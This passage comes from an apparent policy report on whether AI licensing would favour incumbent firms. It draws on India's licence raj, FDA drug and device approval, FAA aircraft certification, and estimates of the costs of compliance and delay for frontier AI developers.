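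Large established firms might have entered the market by adapting their existing factories, but the rule on new articles stopped them. They needed a licence for that too, and officials could refuse it on the same ground.

The government could revoke an unused licence if the holder had not taken "effective steps" in time. But under the Registration and Licensing of Industrial Undertakings Rules, 1952, ordering a substantial part of the machinery through a firm order or putting up a substantial part of the building counted as an effective step. Hazari found very little follow-up. Even the authorities in charge did not fully know how much investment they had licensed.

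Of the Birla group's 375 approved projects, Hazari found 209 that needed foreign machinery but had no record of going before the Capital Goods Committee. He wrote that in a rash mood one might say the group did not follow up about half its licences. The figure is shaky because the committee had approved another 119 Birla projects that were missing from the licensing files, and some of these may have been among the 209 under other descriptions.

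His check of company accounts found that one Birla company, Manjushree Industries, held permissions for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, but had a share capital of 5,000 rupees, or about $1,000, and almost nothing else. Another won a licence to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the licence to a tea company under the same management.

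Hazari concluded that the group tended to pre-empt capacity in many industries. He left open whether this had kept competitors out. To settle that, he would have had to find the firms that officials refused or that never applied, and work out what they would have built.

### Did the large houses get more than their share?

Hazari's final report covers 28 large business houses between 1959 and June 1966. They made about 21 per cent of all applications and received about 21 per cent of all approvals, so officials were no more likely to approve their applications than anyone else's. They received about 38 per cent of the approved investment, close to their share of the investment that applicants had proposed. Their advantage therefore came mostly from applying often and for big projects. A licensing system can favour incumbents even if officials treat every application alike.

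Licensing showed signs of favouring larger business groups in the early years. In 1959, large and medium-sized groups made 20 per cent of private applications and won 28 per cent of private approvals. By 1964–66 the shares were 29 and 30 per cent. The Birla group's share of approved private investment rose from 10.5 per cent in 1959 to 24.7 per cent in 1960, then fell to 15.5 per cent in 1964–66.

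The Hazari report caused an uproar in Parliament, and in 1967 the government appointed a committee, later chaired by Subimal Dutt, to find out whether the large houses had gained an undue advantage. It reported in 1969. According to the 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*, the committee found that officials had colluded in giving the same house several licences in one industry, and that firms had built more capacity than their licences allowed and then asked the government to legalise the excess.

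The committee's figures look milder in Indian Liberals' *An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969), a pamphlet sympathetic to business that reprints some of its tables. The committee counted 73 large houses, together with the smaller companies linked to them:

| Licence holder | Licences | Share of all licences | Still unused after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 large houses | 2,387 | 23.8% | 9.3% |
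| 60 large independent companies | 417 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Other companies | 4,377 | 43.7% | 12.4% |
| Individuals | 447 | 4.5% | 20.4% |

By this measure the large houses left fewer licences unused than smaller companies did. The pamphlet quotes the committee as concluding that the large industrial sector as a whole had not obtained a disproportionate share. The committee blamed three houses for much of the poor performance and found evidence of pre-emption in only a few cases.

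These figures are not enough to exonerate the licensing system. A count of licences gives a small workshop the same weight as a steel mill, a flaw noted in the pamphlet. An unused licence also matters more when it is held by a group that already sells the product than by an individual who has run out of money, since only the group gains from the shortage. Still, a few aggressive groups seem to have done most of the pre-empting, which is a narrower charge than Hazari's critics of big business wanted to make.

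The evidence of spending on influence is thinner. A speaker in the Lok Sabha (1969), the lower house of Parliament, quoted an official commission's finding that entrepreneurs had to spend large sums just to get a licence, including on offices in Delhi, lavish parties and highly paid "contact-men". The pamphlet, though written in defence of business, says that large parts of business tacitly approved of controls because they could manipulate them.

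Hazari thought licensing had done some good in the late 1950s, when its implicit promise of a near-monopoly encouraged firms to enter new industries. He argued that entrepreneurs no longer needed that encouragement by the mid-1960s, and he strongly doubted that the licences had steered investment where the plan wanted it.

### Krueger's estimate of the rents

Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) used India as one of its two cases. Her model covers import licences, though it fits any licence that limits supply. In the model, people either grow food or distribute imported goods. When the government limits imports, their price rises and whoever holds an import licence earns a rent. People then leave farming to compete for licences until the average income in the import business, counting those who get no licence, falls to what a farmer earns.

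Say that M units of imports each bring in a margin of m above their price abroad, that D people are enough to distribute them, and that S more people are trying to get licences. If farmers earn w, people stop switching when

w = m·M/(D + S), which rearranges to w·S = m·M − w·D.

The right-hand side is the rent, the margin left after paying the people who do useful work. The left-hand side is what the licence-seekers could have earned on farms. With 100 units, a margin of $3 per unit, a wage of $1 and 100 distributors, the rent is $200 and 200 people spend their time seeking it. Society loses the whole rent in addition to the usual loss from the restriction, whereas four equal firms in Tullock's contest use up only three-quarters of the prize.

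Krueger estimated that India's rents in 1964 totalled 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Imports accounted for 10.3 billion rupees. The rest came from price-controlled goods such as steel and cement, cheap bank loans, railways and public investment.

The import figure is based on an estimate by a government committee on corruption, which put the market value of an import licence at between 100 and 500 per cent of its face value. To be cautious, Krueger used 75 per cent of the value of India's imports. The total is sensitive to this assumption, and would have been about 5.6 per cent of national income at 50 per cent and about 9 per cent at 100 per cent.

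A bigger problem with reading the 7.3 per cent as waste is that Krueger estimated the value of the rents and assumed that people used up resources worth the same amount in competing for them. If a trader paid an official 1,000 rupees for a licence, the money changed hands and nobody lost working time, except to the extent that people competed to become officials. Competition would also use up less of the rent if only a few families had a real chance of a licence.

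The estimate also leaves out industrial licences, but it is relevant to them because the government allocated many import licences for materials based on factory capacity, so a firm might build an extra plant merely to qualify for more materials. Krueger argued that this made it rational to hold idle capacity. Mehta reported in his booklet that plants were running at 40 per cent of capacity, which he attributed to shortages of foreign exchange, materials and infrastructure.

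### How India dismantled the system

The government first loosened industrial licensing in 1966, when it freed 40 industries, including bicycles, cement boards and sewing machines. After the Dutt report, it brought them back under licensing in 1970 and expected the largest business groups to keep mainly to heavy industry and a list of core sectors. For other firms, it raised the licensing exemption for new plants to 10 million rupees. Evidence that big groups had exploited the controls thus led to more controls on those groups. The pamphlet's author complained that the committee had recommended more of the system whose abuses it described.

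India removed industrial licensing in two main steps. In March 1985 Rajiv Gandhi's government freed 25 broad groups of industries from licensing, at first only for firms that were neither part of the large business houses nor foreign-controlled. In July 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis, the government freed nearly all other industries. It also stopped requiring large houses to get separate approval under monopoly law before expanding.

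The 1991 policy built on a detailed study of the licences that Rakesh Mohan, an adviser in the Ministry of Industry, and his colleague Vandana Aggarwal wrote in 1990, according to The 1991 Project's *In 1990, Rakesh Mohan and Vandana Aggarwal write a research paper*. Economists had documented the system's defects more than twenty years earlier.

The reformers kept licences for 18 industries, for reasons that included national security, hazardous chemicals and protection of the environment. They treated permission to add capacity separately from permission to do something dangerous, and most of the requirements they removed were of the first kind. Parliament never repealed the 1951 Act (The India Forum, *The Political Necessity of the Licence-Permit Raj*).

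### What happened when the licences went

*The Road to the 1991 Industrial Policy Reforms and Beyond* (Mohan, 2018) estimates that India's economy had grown to about five times its 1991 size in real terms. The end of licensing does not explain all of that growth, and licensing does not explain all of India's earlier economic problems, because other policies changed too. *Dismantling the License Raj* (Irwin, 2025) describes how India began removing import controls in the same month that it freed its industries from licensing. India also devalued the rupee and opened many industries to foreign investors. A steel user that grew after 1991 might have gained from cheaper imported steel, from a foreign partner or from no longer needing a licence to expand.

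Philippe Aghion, Robin Burgess, Stephen Redding and Fabrizio Zilibotti tried to isolate the effect of licensing in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (2008). They followed registered manufacturing in 16 Indian states from 1980 to 1997 and used the fact that the government had freed some industries in 1985 and others in 1991. They also sorted states by whether their labour laws favoured workers or employers. In simplified form, they estimated

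output = state-industry effect + year effect + a × (industry delicensed) + b × (industry delicensed × state's labour law).

Because b measures only whether delicensed textiles did better in some states than in others, a national change that helped the textile industry equally in every state could not affect it. On average, delicensing had no clear effect on output, but delicensed industries grew faster in states whose laws favoured employers than in those whose laws favoured workers. Tariff cuts and the opening to foreign investment did not account for the difference.

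The result is more useful as a warning that averages can hide differences between states than as an estimate of the harm licences did, because firms could enter or expand only where other rules let them. Other economists have also disputed the study's classification of the states' labour laws, which is a matter of legal judgement.

A. V. Chari's *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions* (2011) studied the reform of 1985, six years before the big changes in trade policy. Chari modelled licensing as keeping some firms out and stopping efficient firms from growing, so that too much labour and capital stayed in inefficient ones. He compared factories in industries freed from licensing with those in industries that still needed licences, and estimated that the reform raised productivity in the freed industries by about 22 per cent.

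That is a large gain from changing who may produce how much, but the estimate depends on his model of how firms respond. The government also did not pick the 25 groups at random, and it may have chosen industries that were ready to grow. The share of the gain that came from letting existing firms expand has no obvious parallel in AI licensing, since a developer with an approved model could serve as many customers as it liked.

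In *India Transformed?* (2009), Laura Alfaro and Anusha Chari (a different Chari) used company accounts from 1988 to 2005 to study which firms benefited. The number of private and foreign firms grew, along with their assets and sales. But in industries where state-owned companies and private firms founded before 1985 had held more than half of assets, sales and profits at the start, they generally still did in 2005. The main exception was services, where large new private firms became important.

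*Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size* (2014) examines how the end of compulsory licensing affected small, medium and large firms. After an industry lost its licences, many small firms entered, and labour and capital were better distributed between firms. The large incumbents kept growing. Market share shifted from mid-sized firms to a few very large firms and many small ones, a pattern the paper calls the shrinking middle.

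Ending the licences hurt India's large firms less than would be expected if the licences had been their main protection. Those firms may have owed their position mainly to size, finance and know-how, which would have protected them without licences. Or forty years of licensing may have given them a lead that no reform could quickly erase. Critics of licensing often treat India as proof that licences entrench incumbents, but the studies cannot tell these explanations apart, because India has no comparable industries that never had licences. If licensing did create a lasting lead, repealing a bad AI licence after ten years would not restore the competition it had prevented.

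### The AI advisory of March 2024

In March 2024, India briefly went back to requiring firms to get the government's permission, this time for AI. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory to obtain the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. A few days earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with its answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

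The advisory did not specify how to test a model, how reliable a model had to be or how long officials would take to answer. It gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply. Investors and start-up founders protested, and the deputy minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models instead.

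Two weeks is too short to learn anything about competition, but the episode shows how loosely a government can draft such a rule when it is responding to embarrassment instead of a defined danger. A start-up protected only by a minister's social media post would have had good reason to stay friendly with the minister.

### Rationing and safety

India's licences were valuable because the government limited their number. Each licence the Birla group won left less of the plan's target for other firms. A safety licence has no such limit, since approving one developer's model does not use up anything another developer needs. An AI developer would therefore gain nothing from the main tactic Hazari described, which was to win a licence and leave it unused. His evidence is weak support for the claim that any licence, however designed, invites firms to pre-empt their rivals.

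AI licensing would resemble India's system much more closely if the agency had too few reviewers. Suppose it can complete 12 full reviews a year and three incumbents each submit four versions of their models in January. A newcomer that applies in March would have to wait until the next year, even though no rule limits the number of licences. Incumbents could cause this delay without intending to, because they release more models anyway. Allowing each developer only one application at a time would prevent it. So would automatically cancelling a developer's review slot if it is not ready. Automatic cancellation is safer than relying on a power to cancel, which India had but seldom used.

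Unpublished criteria would bring back the contact-men. Applicants would have to learn the standard by other means, as developers did during the American reviews of 2026, and companies with an office near the regulator would learn it sooner.

India's experience would apply most directly if governments controlled something already scarce. Belfield proposed making access to advanced chips depend on compliance with safety rules, and the SAFE AI Act draft would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Chips are scarce, as foreign exchange was in India in 1964. If officials only cut off developers that broke the rules, the effect on competition might be small. If they began deciding how many chips each developer deserved, their job would be much like that of India's Capital Goods Committee.

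## Whether safety approval for drugs, devices and aircraft favoured large firms

The American agencies that approve drugs, medical devices and aircraft judge safety, so their records are closer precedents for an AI licence than India's.

### New drugs after 1962

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poisonous ingredient of antifreeze. It had tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180.

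Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the agency's power to review drugs before release to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She could delay approval only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review deadline each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where doctors had received samples. Few cases show the value of review before release so clearly.

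Congress passed a stricter law in 1962. It required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if officials did not act in time.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman 1973) estimated what the law cost patients. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman modelled how many new formulas companies wanted to sell, given the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

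Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that demand for useless drugs should collapse within a few years as doctors learn from experience, but demand for the drugs of 1960–62 barely fell over four years. He estimated that each year's missing drugs would have given patients $42 million a year in benefits beyond what they paid. At a 10 per cent interest rate, a permanent stream of such benefits is worth $420 million. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he put the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

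Peltzman also checked expert opinion in the American Medical Association's drug guide, which by his reading cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The law may have kept out some poor drugs, but he calculated that waste had shrunk only about as much as the benefits. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

Peltzman's study drew criticism, including a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal, and it has several weaknesses. The model rests on 15 years of data and does not account for the possibility that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. Research productivity also fell in Britain, which did not pass the American law. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor might prescribe a useless drug for much longer than four years without noticing. Most important for AI, Peltzman left out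 drug safety. His study is evidence that stricter approval can deprive people of useful products, but he did not estimate how many disasters like thalidomide stricter approval prevents.

Peltzman's figures show no sign that approval raised buyers' trust in new drugs, the effect that Carpenter and colleagues modelled. New drugs' share of sales a year after launch fell from about 8 to 4 per cent, even though the price gap between new and old drugs narrowed.

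Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, grouped American drug companies by research spending and used productivity trends in Britain to isolate the effect of FDA rules. He found that small firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms apparently gained, because the sales they won from weaker competition outweighed a moderate loss of productivity. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

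This is the strongest evidence that safety approval can entrench incumbents, and it matches the theory of raising rivals' costs. The British comparison probably understates the effect because, as Peltzman pointed out, British companies relied on American sales, so the American law would have discouraged some of their research too.

### How an impartial regulator can favour incumbents

Stigler advised economists to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, and by that reasoning Thomas's result would suggest capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter rejected this inference in *Protection without Capture* (2004). He modelled a regulator whose officials have no interest in any firm's profits and want only to protect their agency's reputation for safety.

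The officials see test results as they come in and may approve a product at any time, but they cannot undo the damage to their reputation if the product turns out to be dangerous. Delay annoys patients who want the product but provides more evidence, so the officials wait until further evidence is no longer worth the delay.

How long they wait depends on how uncertain they are at the start. If V is the variance of their initial beliefs about a product's danger, then after t months of testing it falls to

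S = 1/(1/V + t/σ²),

where σ² measures how noisy the tests are. Part of V comes from the product and part from the company. In Carpenter's model the company's part is 1 for a firm that officials have never dealt with, and 1/(1 + M) for a firm with M approved products and none pending.

Suppose the product's part of V is 1 and σ² is 6. To simplify Carpenter's rule, suppose also that officials wait until S falls to 0.5 and then approve any product that looks safe enough. A newcomer starts with V = 2 and waits nine months. A company with nine approved products starts with V = 1.1 and waits about six and a half months, even though the two companies' products are equally safe and neither company has lobbied. Carpenter showed that a familiar company can get faster approval even when its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

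Better tests would reduce the gap in waiting times. If σ² were 2, the newcomer would wait three months and the familiar company about 2.2 months. Spending on better tests for AI models might therefore help newcomers more than rules on lobbying would.

Carpenter also predicted early-entrant protection, in which the first products in a market get faster approval than later ones. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them. The other 40,000 still need a treatment and will press the agency to hurry. A second drug that works equally well would help 24,000 of them, and a perfect one would help all 40,000, so officials feel less pressure to approve a second drug quickly than they did the first. Urgency drops most between the first drug and the second. An agency that had already approved three similar AI models might likewise hear few complaints about delays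 to the fourth.

Carpenter cited several studies of the FDA that fit his model. Mary Olson found that drugs approved in 1990–92 were reviewed faster when the company had more employees, did more research and had submitted more applications before. Other researchers, including Carpenter, found that drugs took longer to approve when they entered a market after several others. But a captured agency might produce the same patterns, so Carpenter proposed ways to distinguish capture from his own explanation. If larger companies have an advantage because the agency is more familiar with them, size should matter much less once researchers account for past applications. The advantage of entering a market early should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture it should depend on how well producers are organised.

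The model does not rule out capture at the FDA or any other agency, and Carpenter noted that political influence would add to the advantages of familiarity and early entry. But the model gives critics of licensing a reason to expect incumbents to benefit even without corruption. Supporters cannot promise firms an equal footing merely by keeping lobbyists away from officials, because even an honest agency would know Google better than it knew a start-up. Extra testers for first-time applicants would address that problem more directly.

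### The price of being first

For medical devices, early entry seems to be a disadvantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than later ones. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. *Study*, a Fierce Biotech article on an earlier version of the paper, put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

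Fierce Biotech reported that small private firms, with revenue below $500 million, accounted for 14 per cent of follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of new kinds. That does not prove that the delay deterred them, since they may also lack the money for pioneering research.

Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the delay in reviewing pioneers' devices. Reviews became shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Officials seem to have been slow mainly because they had not yet decided what evidence to ask for. Drugs may differ because a new one often goes through the same kind of trial as its predecessors.

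New abilities in frontier AI usually appear first in an incumbent's model. If the agency needed extra time to work out how to test each one, the incumbent would be delayed and its followers would have a chance to catch up, so licensing might entrench the leaders less than the drug studies suggest. A start-up with an unusual system would be worse off, because it would have to spend its investors' money while the agency learned how to test the system.

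### Devices that moved to lighter review

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company about $75 million on average. Most Class II devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and clearance costs about $24 million. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register. The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies.

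The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used four decades of records to compare these devices with similar ones that the FDA did not move. Companies could not easily predict the moves, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

Entry rose sharply when devices moved from Class III to Class II. Before the change, the average type of device attracted a completely new firm about every 14 years, and afterwards about every two. Established firms also entered more often. Submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the firms with the least FDA experience, compared with about 50 per cent among the most experienced. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that one was a subsidiary of an incumbent. Prices hardly changed. Serious injuries did not rise consistently, although the preferred estimate suggests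 that hospital admissions may have increased.

After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell by about 32 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 per cent, which is surprising because the devices no longer had to pass a safety review.

Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, Class II approval gave manufacturers some protection in court, which they lost when a device moved to Class I. Larger companies, which had more to lose in court, increased their safety research most. Changes in 2015 covered devices that had no such protection, and their safety did not improve.

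In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the injury figures in an earlier version of the study. He pointed out that the FDA's database began to include hospital reports in 1991 and manufacturer reports in 1996, around the time many devices moved to Class I, so counts from before and after may measure different things. He also doubted that the Class III results apply to other high-risk devices, because the FDA chose to move the ones that looked safest. Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces the reporting of serious events, and that better reporting would not explain why the 2015 round had no effect.

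The evidence on entry is more convincing than the evidence on safety, and it supports critics of licensing, especially their claim that approval costs weigh most on inexperienced firms. But Rogers also found that safety improved on average only for device types that had been around for about 30 years if they moved out of Class III, or about 63 years if they moved out of Class II. Frontier models are only a few years old. Rogers's explanation also relies on courts collecting damages, which Shavell's argument suggests they could not do in full after an AI catastrophe. The device studies are therefore a better argument for relaxing an AI licence as officials learn more than for never requiring one.

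### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* bases its plan for AI on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It credits the system with a remarkable record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. The figure dates from 2024, before a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. It also leaves out the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

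The FAA deputises some of a manufacturer's own employees to do part of the certification. It used to appoint them itself, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a programme with some 1,500 Boeing employees.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it much more powerful during development. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

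A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood the software, partly because Boeing had spread information about it across many documents. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. It found that deputised Boeing employees had sometimes known of problems without telling the agency, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the deputised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. At the end of 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each deputised employee and barred companies from interfering with their work.

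An AI agency short of experts might deputise developers' staff too. These staff would have an even stronger conflict of interest than the paid verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, because they would work for the applicants.

Aircraft certification also favours established designs. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing certified the MAX as an amended version of it, so the review concentrated on what had changed. A newcomer with a new airliner would have to certify everything. The billions of dollars it takes to develop an airliner, rather than the certification rules, probably kept rivals out of the market that Boeing and Airbus share. But easier certification gave Boeing a reason to stretch an old design, and the danger in the MAX arose from the way its new engines and software interacted with that design. If an AI agency reviewed only the differences between a model and its approved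 predecessor, incumbents would reach the market more cheaply and testers might miss similar interactions.

### Where AI fits the approval model

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered whether approval regulation, which combines a required minimum of experiments with a government licence, would suit frontier AI. They found four areas where it fits poorly.

Officials must be able to define the product they are approving, but AI developers keep changing theirs. They also need some idea of the odds of harm. A trial can show that a drug damages the liver in one patient in 500, but no trial yields a similar figure for a model escaping human control. That harm could also spread well beyond the model's users. A drug company is responsible for its drug, while one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public.

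Carpenter and Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would be a poor fit for AI. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could overcome some of the problems, and did not rule out approval altogether.

*Certified Safe*, published later that year, is more hopeful. It argues that few companies can afford to build dangerous models, that they all develop models in similar stages, and that approval forces them to disclose information only they have. Under its plan, a developer would need permission before training a model. During training, officials and the developer would together list safety requirements and plan an experiment for each. Once the model passed, the developer could release it under ongoing conditions.

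The plan, like the development licence Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would cover theft and internal use before release. But according to the plan, nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements or designed reliable experiments to check them. Writing the list jointly could also favour incumbents, which have staff to negotiate each line and have usually been through the process before. Stern's result suggests that published requirements would disadvantage newcomers less, even if developers found them easier to game.

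Safety approval disadvantaged small companies in drugs, and pioneers and firms with little FDA experience in devices. In aircraft, it would disadvantage a company designing from scratch. Even if an AI licence exempted small companies, a newcomer that reached the frontier would be applying for the first time, with an unfamiliar design and no approved model to amend.

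## Whether approval costs matter when a frontier model costs billions

A newcomer at the frontier would probably wait longer for its first approval than an incumbent would, and the paperwork would take a larger share of its budget. A licence keeps such a firm out only if these burdens turn a project worth doing into one that loses money. Let V be the revenue a developer expects from a new model, after the cost of running it, and T the cost of training it. F is the cost of complying with the licence and D is the loss from delay. Without a licence, the developer goes ahead if V is greater than T. With one, it needs V − T to exceed F + D, so the licence deters only developers for whom

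0 < V − T < F + D.

Leaving delay aside for now, a $50 million compliance bill would add 2.5 per cent to the costs of a developer with a $2 billion training budget. It would change the decision to train the model only if the developer expected to earn between $2 billion and $2.05 billion, and nobody can forecast revenue in this industry that precisely. The same bill would double the costs of a developer with a $50 million training budget, which would have to expect more than $100 million from its model instead of more than $50 million.

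The firms in the gap could include a future major competitor, because V averages over success and failure, and a newcomer at the frontier usually fails. Suppose ten newcomers each have a one-in-ten chance of earning $21 billion and otherwise earn nothing. Each expects $2.1 billion, which is $100 million more than it would spend on training. If compliance and delay together cost $150 million, all ten stay out, and on average one of them would have become a major competitor. In Portugal the cheaper rules mostly brought in small firms that often failed, but deterring entry could do more harm in a market where a few firms earn very large returns.

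The condition also leaves out the risk of refusal. If a developer expects $2.5 billion from a model and officials turn down one application in ten, it loses $250 million on average, five times the compliance cost. An incumbent that has been through the process can judge that risk better than a newcomer, so vague criteria would probably deter more entry than fees would.

### What training and compliance cost

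Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that training costs for the most computing-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A reasonable budget for a leading developer is therefore $2 billion, since it also pays for failed experiments and staff.

Firms behind the leaders can spend much less. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research. A run that just reaches the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on high-end chips, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. A $50 million compliance bill would add more than a third to that cost for a firm that has only just come under the law, compared with 2.5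 per cent for the leaders.

Estimates of compliance costs are harder to apply to frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of its AI Act estimated that a high-risk AI system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 per cent in all. The estimate was for products such as software that sorts job applications, and most of that work scales with the product. Frontier testing doesn't scale in the same way, because checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes similar effort whoever trained it.

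California's SB 53 asks mainly for documents and incident reports. A team of ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and a developer that already writes safety reports would need fewer people. A licence that requires experiments would cost more. A plausible guess is $50 million, which is about midway between what medical device makers spent on the FDA's lighter review and on full approval. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would earn that much in about seven hours.

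### What a month's wait costs

Delay can cost a developer far more than compliance. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead over its nearest competitor and earns $500 million a month from its model until the competitor catches up. If it must wait 30 days, the review window in the American reviews of 2026, it loses a third of its lead and $500 million, which is ten times the compliance bill.

Three months is close to the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index of test scores designed to stay consistent over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

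The size of the lead depends on when one measures it and which tests one uses. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew because no better open-weight model appeared afterwards. A 30-day wait would use up almost half of a 64-day lead but only a sixth of a 177-day one. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind in July 2024, while the newsletter SemiAnalysis, using four other benchmarks, treats it as the model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then more than a year old. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. A month is a substantial part of the lead on all but the longest of these estimates.

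The $500 million loss assumes that the competitor does not also wait. If every developer waits 30 days, the leader still reaches customers three months before the next firm, and its revenue arrives a month late. On $2.5 billion of revenue, at an interest rate of 12 per cent a year, that delay costs about $25 million. A uniform, punctual review is therefore a modest burden for the firms that undergo it. Review becomes expensive when some competitors escape it, for example by being based abroad or falling below a threshold, or when the agency takes longer over newcomers than over firms it knows.

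Followers that escape the review would still face some of the delay. A follower that trains on the outputs of the leader's model, as a White House official accused Moonshot of doing, cannot start that training until the model is on sale. Delaying the leader by a month therefore delays the follower too, though by less if the follower relies mostly on its own research.

Incumbents also lose less from a delay because they can keep selling their older models. If the new model would earn $500 million a month and the old one earns $300 million, a month's delay costs the incumbent $200 million, or 40% of the new model's revenue. A newcomer loses all of its model's revenue for that month and still has to pay its staff.

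Frequent releases need not lengthen the delay that review causes. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Claude Fable 5. If officials reviewed each version for 30 days, and the company submitted each one as soon as it was ready, new versions would still arrive every 84 days, each about a month late. The delay would grow with each release if the agency could review only one version at a time and each review took longer than the interval between versions.

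### How concentrated the market already is

The number of frontier developers depends on how strictly one defines the frontier. The Reuters report on the Senate talks named three American companies, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* put about five in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The list is longer if it includes foreign developers and those slightly behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) also names Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among the developers Moonshot overtook. With Amazon, that makes at least eight firms at or near the frontier.

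Revenue is far more concentrated than ability. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary that argues for opening up the AI market, cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. If both shares describe the same market, a closed developer earns about six times as much as an open one for the same amount of use, so an open developer would need six times the usage to cover the same compliance cost. The commentary also says three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and a newcomer may have to rent from one of them while competing with it.

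These figures suggest that the cost of chips already limits entry, so a licence might make little difference. But in a market this small, the few firms that do enter matter a great deal. Moonshot's release of its weights gave anyone with enough hardware a model comparable to the best closed ones, and a licence requirement that stopped one such release would remove much of the competition on price.

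### Firms near a threshold

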